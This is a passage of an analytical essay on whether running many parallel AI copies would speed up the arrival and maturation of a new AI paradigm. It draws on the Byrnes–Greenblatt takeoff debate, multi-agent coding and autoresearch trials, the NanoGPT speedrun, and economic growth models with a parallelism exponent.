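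Looking only at famous cases probably exaggerates the pattern. Governments tend to pay for crash programmes when success already looks likely. American leaders committed to building the atomic bomb only after British scientists had argued that it was feasible. So the best-known hurried projects nearly all started from known principles, and we can't conclude from their success that a similar effort to find new principles would have failed. Nobody made such an effort to find a theory of gravity in 1907, for example.

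Stories about discoveries can mislead in the other direction, by making lone thinkers look more important than they were. Heisenberg later described a breakthrough on the island of Helgoland, but Physics Today points out that he probably did much of the work before and after the trip, and that Born and Jordan made equally important contributions. Einstein later claimed that pure mathematics had led him to his field equations, but Janssen and Renn found in his papers from the time that physical arguments and the failed theory of 1913 played a large part.

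Japan's Fifth Generation project may be the closest thing to a deliberate attempt to hurry a new paradigm in AI. Between 1982 and 1992, the government and leading computer companies tried to build intelligent machines from many processors that carried out logical deductions in parallel. They produced working computers, but the field moved on to other methods. Most of the effort went into one approach that the project's leaders chose at the start, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a company used 200,000 copies to pursue hundreds of approaches at once.

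## From a first working version to a mature paradigm

Japan's Fifth Generation computers worked, but the approach behind them never matured. A company that wanted its automated researchers to produce a new paradigm would need more than a first working version. Developing a paradigm takes roughly four stages.

| Stage | Work | Serial depth | Parallel breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Finding the concepts and deciding what kind of system to build | Unknown, possibly decades | Small while nobody can list the options |
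| First demonstration | Getting a small system to do something that existing methods can't | Many short cycles of building and testing | Moderate, since teams can test variants side by side |
| Scaling up | Training much larger systems, which takes chips, data and new software | A few long runs, each planned from the last | Large within each run, but few companies can afford several of the largest at once |
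| Refinement and tooling | Making the system cheap, reliable and easy to use | Mostly short chains, though some improvements need large models | Very large |

Maturation consists of scaling up and refinement, and researchers disagree enormously about how much work it takes. The total may not matter much for a company with many copies. If refinement takes 10,000 person-years and divides perfectly, a thousand people need ten years, while 200,000 copies working at human speed need 18 days. The length of the chains of dependent steps within each stage matters more, as does the number of large runs that must happen one after another.

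### Byrnes's case for a very short maturation

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a new paradigm will need hardly any maturation. Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to future AI, thinks language models will never become artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks ASI will require a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He guesses that ASI is 5 to 25 years away, and that most of the work will come before the new paradigm looks relevant. Once the paradigm does something impressive that language models can't, he expects ASI to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, done within two years at most. A single training run might be enough.

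The argument starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer part, made of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out knowing nothing. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and that design didn't change much after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. If researchers found the algorithm, they wouldn't need a separate project to teach it robotics or industrial design, because it could learn those subjects by itself, as people do.

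Byrnes also compares the new paradigm with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, which Byrnes thinks makes them useful early but leaves no clear way to go far beyond what people already know.

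Finally, Byrnes can't see what would stop the new paradigm partway. The obstacle would have to allow impressive results but prevent superhuman ones, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Developers could immediately add more artificial neurons, run them faster or make copies, and anyone stuck on a detail could consult some 100,000 papers about the brain. Byrnes doesn't expect computing power to be an obstacle either. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system, and that ten or so H100s could do it in a couple of weeks.

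On this view, nearly all the serial depth is in the first two stages, and copies of today's models would do little to shorten it. Byrnes expects language models to help in the search only in the way that programming libraries and Google do. That was easier to believe in June 2025 than it is now. Anthropic now estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development work, though most of that work is probably within deep learning.

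### What the Riemann proof changes

If a simple core exists, Byrnes has to explain why decades of work and billions of dollars have not uncovered it. He points to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It is still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, presumably because it is hard. He adds that this difficulty doesn't mean the proof has to be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found.

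In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Byrnes's basic point still holds, because a valuable result did go unfound for 167 years. But the hypothesis is no longer an example of a problem that might stay unsolved for decades more. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Guesses about when a new paradigm will arrive could be just as far off.

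The proof is also evidence against the view that language models are only tools. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search but credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is not something a search engine could offer. Claude also couldn't have copied the proof from human text, so existing knowledge doesn't seem to strictly limit what models can discover, at least in mathematics.

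It is harder to say whether Claude found a new framing. Tao said in March that the problem probably needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof may contain either, but it is 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version grew to more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The proof is far from elegant so far, though mathematicians may find a shorter version. They are also still checking a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

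### Why others expect a gradual rise

Greenblatt, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, replied that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models, and it would pass through several levels of usefulness before it surpassed people. It would also work first at a very large scale. Greenblatt expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

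Greenblatt doubts that a simple core means a paradigm will mature quickly. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but making them as good as they are took many years of research. Byrnes couldn't see what the obstacle would be, but Greenblatt suggests that the first version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take time.

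Chess and Go programs took many years to get from amateur level to beating the best players, so the history of board games supports Byrnes's argument less than AlphaZero alone does. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero took 30 to 300 times as much computing to reach a strongly superhuman level as to reach a skilled human's level.

How long it takes to increase a new paradigm's computing 300-fold depends on how much the first impressive version uses. If that version runs on one graphics card, a company can use 300 cards the same day. If it already fills the largest cluster in the world, the company has to wait for more chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a trend of 4.5-fold annual growth in the computing used for the largest training runs, with a guess that growth will slow to about 3.5-fold. At those rates, an increase of 30 to 300 times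 takes between two and five years. Extra copies would shorten this only if they found more efficient methods or got chips built faster.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on 20 or so separate innovations, each hard to discover. The commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes, each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with only some of them should be useful too. Someone replied that researchers may find the parts in a different order. A person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine developed from simpler working ones. Byrnes agreed that early versions would work badly, but thought that until they were almost complete, they would do nothing that language models couldn't already do.

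Suppose there are 20 such innovations and each takes three months to find. If each depends on the one before, the whole set takes five years, but if researchers can look for all of them at once, it takes three months. The genome limits how complicated the finished design can be, but not how long people would need to work it out, so it doesn't show which case is more likely.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about whether imitation could help develop the new paradigm. Greenblatt thinks developers would add it to get useful results sooner, which would make the rise in capability more gradual. Byrnes expects that any system relying on imitation would be no better than a language model. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that, by this comparison, language models would already be doing much of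 people's work before the new paradigm overtook the best humans. Overtaking them would take a year or two and enormous computing resources, unlike a sudden breakthrough by a small team.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to ASI in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario is much broader and allows up to two years. Greenblatt's range for the whole transition is six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. This overlaps with Byrnes's range, so their calendar forecasts differ less than their estimates of the work involved.

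### How much refinement did language models need?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) later used the history of language models to examine whether machine-learning researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start on a new kind of system, or need many thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements. In 2018, Paul Christiano leaned strongly towards the first answer. He guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could have nearly matched the best results of 2017 in three years (60 person-years of work) if they had 2017's computers, data and ordinary software.

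At Epoch AI's estimated rate of one doubling every eight months, training efficiency would have risen about 4,000-fold between 2018 and 2026. Byrnes puts the gain from better learning algorithms at less than tenfold. He leaves out the transformer and the 2022 correction to how much data to use, the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found explain most of the larger estimate.

Byrnes's example is nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. Byrnes roughly breaks this 600-fold fall in cost into factors of 6 from cheaper chips, 8 from better data, 2.5 from better use of the hardware, and only 5 from better learning algorithms.

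Others think Byrnes has underestimated the progress. One commenter listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and said that one of them, a training method called Muon, roughly doubles efficiency. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025, the computing needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including gains from later training. But a commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, produced most of that result.

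Even if Byrnes's estimate is right, it doesn't show that maturation takes little work. He leaves out training on human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning because their benefits are hard to express as efficiency, but these methods turned text predictors into useful assistants. His figures also don't reflect a lot of engineering. As companies connect more chips, engineers have to work hard just to keep the same share of them busy. According to the commenter, large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical capacity in 2019 and mostly around 40% to 55% in later years. That gain is less than twofold, but the runs would have been impossible without the engineering.

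Some refinement also has to wait until models are trained at larger scale. Epoch AI notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, so small experiments could have undervalued them.

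### An estimate from the age of past landmarks

In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander responds to people who think human-level general AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He tries to estimate how soon a new paradigm will arrive without deciding what it will look like. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again.

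Suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last landmark and the next one. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. If so, at least three quarters of it have passed, and the time left is at most a third of the time already elapsed. More generally, if the last landmark came *a* years ago,

chance of a new one within *t* years = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

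Alexander dates the transformer to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen.

| Chance of a new landmark | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | within 3 years | within 5 years |
| 50% | within 9 years | within 16 years |
| 75% | within 27 years | within 48 years |
| 90% | within 81 years | within 144 years |

Alexander emphasises the first row because 3 to 5 years is about as long as many people expect language models alone to need. He thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula suggests, since the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will increasingly help.

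The formula uses a single date for each estimate, so the result depends heavily on which landmark is chosen. If deep learning began in 1986, when backpropagation became popular, the 25% point moves from 5 years to 13. The estimated wait also grows as time passes without a new advance. In 2018, a year after the transformer, the formula would have given a 25% chance of an equally big advance within four months. If none arrives by 2029, it will give a 25% chance within another four years.

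Using more of the history gives a somewhat longer wait. Alexander lists three advances at least as big as the transformer after the perceptron of 1958: multi-layer networks, modern deep learning and the transformer itself. That is three in 68 years, or one every 23 years. If the chance is the same each year, there is a 25% chance of another within about six and a half years and a 50% chance within 16. This estimate treats the tiny field of the 1960s as typical, so it may be too pessimistic.

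Alexander says the time between advances usually stays about constant, because a growing number of researchers makes up for the problems getting harder. But the gaps on his list, from multi-layer networks onwards, are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Progress may have sped up, but the latest entries, chatbots and reasoning models, are also smaller advances than deep learning.

An equally big advance may also fail to supply what language models lack. If only half of such advances would supply it, the chance of getting the right one within 3 to 5 years falls from about one in four to about one in eight, which is still too high to dismiss. The estimate supports Alexander's claim that needing a new paradigm doesn't guarantee that powerful AI is far away, but it can't show how much running many AI copies would shorten the wait.

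### Can the next paradigm skip the scaling?

The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander argues that most of those five years went into scaling up, and that companies won't have to repeat this because they already have the chips. Byrnes makes a similar point about the five years from the first large language models to GPT-4, when companies also had to build data centres and train large numbers of experts.

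At 4.5-fold growth a year, computing for the largest training runs rises about 1,800-fold in five years, but a company that already has 100,000 H100s doesn't have to wait for that growth. Suppose it starts with a demonstration that took 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and makes each run ten times as large as the last, up to 10<sup>26</sup>. That takes six runs, each dependent on the one before. The last would take about 29 days, the fifth about three, and all six about 32. Most of the delay would come from working out what went wrong after each run, and faster and better researchers could shorten that work.

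Between 2017 and 2022, researchers lacked chips, but they also had to learn how to train models on human feedback and how much data to give them. A new paradigm could bring similar problems that appear only in large models, just as the xenon problem appeared only once the first big plutonium reactor was running. It might also run poorly on existing chips. Byrnes thinks graphics processors would work well enough after some software development, while a commenter argued that brain-like networks would be limited by how fast chips can move data.

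Alexander also thinks leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies test the proposals they already have. Copies would be very useful for this testing if one of the proposals is right and a small test can show its value. Good ideas can lie unused, as backpropagation did.

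But a new paradigm has to compete with a mature one. Byrnes expects it to attract little money or attention until it can do something language models can't, which becomes harder as language models improve. Idle copies could still run small experiments on it, but the large runs would be harder to approve, because the final one would take 100,000 H100s away from the company's existing models for a month.

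## What teams of AI agents have gained by working in parallel

Since 2025, companies and researchers have published trials in which several AI agents share one task. These trials give some direct evidence of how much an extra copy adds, though most of the tasks were software projects or tuning problems.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately. In others they reported to a coordinator, discussed the task with each other, or did both. A team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

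In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63%, against 35% for single agents. One member could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effect on the business. On PlanCraft, where agents make objects in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 57%, the best kind of team 35%, and agents working separately only 17%. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, but only the work of a third agent was necessary.

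Across the six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because coordination used up computing power and there was less room for improvement.

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between finance and Minecraft by the number of dependent steps, and the stone wall example supports this. But they reached that explanation after reading the agents' logs. The two sets of tasks scored almost the same, 0.41 and 0.42, on a complexity measure meant to capture such dependence, so no one could have used the measure to predict which set would divide well.

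Four agents did worse than one in the Minecraft experiment because they had to share one agent's budget, so the result also doesn't mean that extra copies would do harm. A company with spare chips could give every copy a full budget. The first copy could then still make the wall in three steps, and the others would contribute nothing.

### From one agent to 1,024

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft Research, kept the time fixed and let the budget grow with the number of agents. In *Agensh*, up to 1,024 agents running the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, had six hours to recreate a large existing program from scratch, without internet access. No agent was in charge. Each announced a task, did it, tested the result and merged it into the shared code. The score is the share of tests the new program passed.

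| Agents | Average score on five programs | Score on pandoc | Time to pass 30% on pandoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% | 2 to 6 hours |
| 8 | 20.7% | – | 90 minutes |
| 32 | 26.5% | – | 60 minutes |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% | 30 minutes |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% | – |

On pandoc, which converts documents from one format to another, sixteen times as many agents took a third of the time to pass 30%. That puts the parallelisation exponent at about 0.4, though the half-hour checkpoints make this estimate very rough. Pandoc gained more than the average program, perhaps because agents can work on different document formats separately. Even on pandoc, going from 128 to 1,024 agents added only four points.

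In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in small organisations, where a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists and they all share one reward. With eight specialists, the score on a set of difficult mathematical proofs rose from 24% to 39%. Much of the benefit came from extra thinking rather than teamwork. A single agent allowed to write as many tokens recovered about four fifths of the organisations' average gain across a range of benchmarks, but by the paper's calculations it took about three times as long. Three times the speed from nine agents would be an exponent of 0.5.

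The organisations didn't help on coding benchmarks. The same set-up lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 benchmarks each, so models may need training in teamwork before extra copies help much. Zarov and colleagues also cite Anthropic tests in which teams of one to a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked for 24 hours. Scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns.

*AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula for how well a team of AI research agents will do:

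score = 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* × log(*γt* + 1) × log(*βN* + 1)

*N* is the number of agents, *t* is the time they have, and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the results. The formula is useful for deciding whether to run more agents or run them for longer. It can't be used to find a minimum time, because the score it gives approaches 100 as *N* grows, however short *t* is. The formula could fit a small team's results well and still be badly wrong about 200,000 copies working for an hour.

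### Where the work stopped dividing

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a case in which 16 agents became no more useful than one. Over two weeks, for just under $20,000, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The work was easy to divide at first, because hundreds of tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system, which was a single huge task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

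Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. Each agent could therefore look for a different bug, whereas before they could reach the bugs only one after another.

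Redrawing the dependency graph did shorten the chain here. But Carlini, not the agents, thought of the new method, and it required a compiler that already worked. Nobody has a finished version of the next paradigm to use in the same way.

The software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser in about a week. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that in an early version, agents claimed tasks in a shared file that only one agent could change at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided difficult tasks, since no agent was responsible for the whole. Cursor had more success when some agents planned the work and others carried out assigned tasks.

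Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes two other causes of delay. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, one small error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. An agent that checked and merged the work of hundreds of others also became a bottleneck. Cursor dropped both arrangements and accepted a small, steady rate of errors. The system then peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour.

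If waiting increases as a team of agents grows, the work may have a long chain of dependent steps. At Cursor, though, much of the waiting came from the agents' rules for working together, and it disappeared when those rules changed. A company that saw its copies waiting would have to try several ways of organising them before it could conclude that the research itself was the cause.

Copies also duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared their notes and still programmed the same two features twice within 13 minutes. The first time, neither could see what the other planned to try. The second time, one had announced its plan, but the other would have had to reread the right note to find out. Assigning different roles can help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up graphics-processor programs. Agents that shared results and had specialised roles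 produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents exploring independently.

Coordination takes resources even when it works. In the app-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. A company that cared more about speed than cost might still prefer a larger team.

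### Autoresearch on many processors

Karpathy's Autoresearch project is closer to AI research. An agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model predicts text better, and repeats. In *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI*, Belio (2026) ran such an agent unattended for 24 hours. It ran 198 experiments and kept 29 changes, which together improved the model's predictions by 2.3% on the standard measure.

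The makers of SkyPilot, a tool for launching computing jobs, gave one Claude Code agent 16 graphics processors instead of one. In eight hours it submitted about 910 experiments, many of them in batches of 10 to 13, and improved the model by 2.9%. They estimate that the same result would have taken 72 hours on a single processor, or nine times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8.

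The 72-hour figure comes from a simulation, not a second run. The speedup equals the increase in experiments per hour, so the simulation apparently assumes that an agent running one experiment at a time would need just as many. It might need fewer, because it could learn from each result before choosing the next test. But the parallel agent tested six model widths in one batch and saw a trend it might have missed by trying one width and moving on.

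Even if the ninefold gain is right, adding more processors may help less. In the 12-stage example, the first ten copies made the search ten times as fast, but going from ten to a hundred only doubled the speed. About three quarters of SkyPilot's improvement came from the first 200 experiments, and the last 200 added almost nothing. SkyPilot concluded that further improvement would take new architectural ideas or longer training runs.

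*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents working in parallel did no better than a single agent on autoresearch, a version of the same problem, though they beat a single agent on three other tasks, in one case by 21%. This doesn't necessarily contradict SkyPilot's result, since one trial compares final scores and the other compares times. If every search runs into the same limit, extra agents may reach it sooner without getting past it.

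Letting the agents communicate did not stop their progress from levelling off. Making them forget their earlier sessions helped, and on one task a team that forgot them finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. The agents may have been stuck on their earlier ideas. If so, adding more agents with the same history would not have been the best remedy.

In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents working on a similar training problem sped up with more processors, but by less than two times with two and less than four times with four. Each experiment took only a few minutes of training, and much of the remaining time went to the agents' reasoning, which extra processors did not shorten. *ENPIRE* (2026) paired each agent with its own robot to test ideas in parallel, and found that more pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to do a task.

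These trials suggest exponents from 0.4 to 0.8. With 200,000 copies, an exponent of 0.4 would give about 130 times the output of one copy, and 0.8 would give about 17,000 times. Trials with a few dozen agents therefore can't determine what a very large company would gain, even if the exponent stayed the same at that size.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants start from the current best program, and any change that speeds up training sets a new record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

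METR estimates that people spent only about 1,650 hours on the contest, which looks like a chain of 82 dependent steps. That is roughly ten months of full-time work for one person, spread over almost two years. Working full time, the 38 contributors could have put in those hours in just over a week, so the slow pace may be due mostly to people working in their spare time. Whether they could have found every improvement in a week depends on how many of the improvements needed earlier ones.

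The estimate is uncertain and probably too low. It leaves out the research that contributors read about elsewhere, and one contributor reported about 500 more hours of thinking and talking about ideas. Another comment from a contributor was that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and many copies of an AI could try such ideas at once.

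In 2026, METR used the contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR estimated that an improvement of 1% takes people about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500.

Six models then each tried to improve on the 78th record, which took about 86 seconds. Each had 32 chips and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%.

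| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human labor, but the size of the improvements, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions, does not. Newer models would probably do better. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, though fixing that would probably not have made the improvements much larger.

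Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, ten agents with $1,000 each might not beat a person with $10,000. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. An agent may pick the low apples faster than any person but be unable to reach the higher ones, and ten copies would only pick the low ones sooner. Some results fit this picture. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Better agents could find the harder improvements. People working with agents might also do better than either alone, but METR did not test this.

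### Two tests of how well research divides

Trammell suggests an experiment to measure the limit on parallel work directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and see how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group can grow before that happens.

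A group that gets further in the time also meets harder problems, so its progress may slow even if its members never duplicate each other's work. Comparing how long the groups take to reach the same score would help separate the effect of harder problems from that of duplicated work.

Agensh, *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* and METR's study each cover only part of the experiment. Agensh has the right design, with one model, a fixed time and up to 1,024 agents, but its task was to recreate an existing program, which is not research. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* used a more suitable problem but compared only one agent with four. METR used the speedrun itself but varied the budget, not the number of agents.

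Researchers could also test whether past improvements had to come in the order they did. The speedrun is well suited to this because its records are public. Someone could add a change from the 80th record directly to the program from the 20th. If it saved about as much time there as it did originally, it did not depend on the records in between. A faster way of loading data might pass, but a training schedule tuned to one version of the program might not.

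METR's study did not do this, but it offers some indirect evidence. The first 18 records mostly adapted techniques already known elsewhere, at a cost of only about $200 for each 1%. A large team could presumably have tried most of those techniques at the start. Later records contained more original ideas.

Even if an improvement works on an early version, people may have thought of it only after studying later ones. One of the contributors METR interviewed found ideas mainly by looking for oddities in trained models, such as a weight that had gone to zero, which could be noticed only after training. Transplanting changes between records would therefore underestimate how long the real chain was.

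### Long proofs

AI systems have completed much longer chains of reasoning in mathematics. OpenAI used several groups of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once. The agents could message each other, but people chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups.

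This is the largest team in any of these cases, and it succeeded on a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. But OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much the other 9,999 helped. The agents may have explored many routes at once, or a few may have made the crucial steps while most repeated each other's work.

One mathematician guiding Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof's 17 million lines of code are a poor guide to serial depth, because parts that don't rely on each other can be written at the same time. The code also doesn't include the failed attempts, some of which may have had to come first.

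A long chain of steps can sometimes be finished in days. An AI system found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. Steps in a proof don't have to wait for a training run to finish, so a fast AI system can get through many of them quickly. This makes mathematics good evidence for the value of serial speed and judgment, but weaker evidence for the value of running many copies. It is also a poor guide to fields where each step needs an experiment.

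### Working without a fixed score

Nearly all these agents had a fixed goal and a reliable way to measure progress toward it. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy hopes to go beyond a single agent following one path and imitate a whole research community. But his method still needs a measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

Adding more agents did not correct a poor goal. Cursor's first browser had an architecture that could not be extended into a complete browser. Lin blames the original instructions, which the agents followed faithfully. Carlini's compiler had a much clearer goal, and the agents largely met it with known techniques. Willison notes that Chris Lattner, who has designed several well-known compilers, called it more like "a competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler.

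*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes the same weakness in research agents working on two commercial systems. The agents saved an estimated eight weeks of engineers' time and abandoned several dead ends. But they did not reliably check whether they were optimising the right measure, so people still designed the evaluations and decided when to change direction.

This matters because the first versions of a new paradigm may score badly by the old paradigm's standards. An autoresearch agent would have discarded Karpathy's tiny transformer after five minutes, and so would a thousand agents with the same instructions. A company could tell some copies to keep working on ideas that score badly, but it would then need another way to decide which of those ideas deserved more time.

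The trials are a better guide to research done after a paradigm's first demonstration. By then researchers usually have a working system to compare new ones against and some agreement about what counts as an improvement. Large teams of agents have already done well under those conditions.

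## Growth models with and without a limit on parallel research

The exponents of 0.4 to 0.8 from trials with AI agents are estimates of λ, a parameter economists first used to describe research by people. Most forecasts of how fast AI will improve once it does its own research use the equation that contains λ, so they share the equation's assumptions about what extra researchers can do.

### The standard equation

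The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain a puzzle. The number of researchers had grown enormously over the previous century, but economic growth had not sped up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through it term by term. In words and symbols, it is

increase in *A* per year = *c* × *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *L*<sup>λ</sup>

*A* is the level of technology. In models of AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing. *L* is the number of researchers, and *c* is a constant that sets their productivity.

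The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to *A* every year, so the percentage growth rate halves whenever *A* doubles. Jones explained the puzzle by arguing that growth in the number of researchers had only just offset this slowdown.

The exponent λ describes the stepping-on-toes effect: duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating many people at once. In the equation, multiplying the number of researchers by *n* has the same effect as making the original researchers work *n*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast.

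| λ | Speed-up from 50 times as many researchers | Increase in researchers needed to go 10 times as fast | Increase needed to do a year's work in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 times | 105,000 times |
| 0.7 | 15 | 27 times | 15 million times |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 316 times | 3.6 trillion times |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 10 billion times | about 10<sup>50</sup> times |

We can't tell from historical data which row is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that when technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the first rate divided by the second equals λ/β, so the data determine this ratio but not λ itself. Suppose efficiency has grown 1.2 times as fast as research effort. λ could be 0.4 with β at one third, or 0.8 with β at two thirds. Fifty times as many researchers would speed up research about fivefold in the first case and 23-fold in the second.

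### Any amount of progress in five minutes

In this model, enough researchers could do a year's work in five minutes, however low λ is. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said this "just can't be right", since adding engineers to a factory can't speed up its progress without limit.

The equation can also be badly wrong over longer periods. The 30-cycle project takes 240 weeks at human speed. With λ at 0.4, fifty times as many researchers who each think fifty times as fast would do research about 240 times as fast, so the equation gives a project time of one week. If the penalty applies to the extra speed as well as the extra numbers, the estimate is about ten weeks. Both estimates are too short, because the project's tests alone take 60 weeks and the equation has no term for how long a step lasts.

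Fitting λ to data from small teams doesn't solve this. In the example project with a 40-month critical path, going from ten workers to a hundred cuts the shortest possible time from 100 months to 40, which gives an exponent of 0.4. Extrapolating from that exponent to 10,000 workers gives a forecast of a little over six months, but the minimum is still 40 months because the exponent is zero beyond a hundred workers.

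Trammell thinks a constant exponent could also be too pessimistic for AI. Each additional person adds less, partly because information passes slowly between human brains and each person knows little about what the others are doing. Language, writing and the internet have each eased this problem. Trammell suggests that AI could ease it much faster, because developers could build a single mind several times as large instead of using several separate ones.

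### What 330,000 copies do in a month

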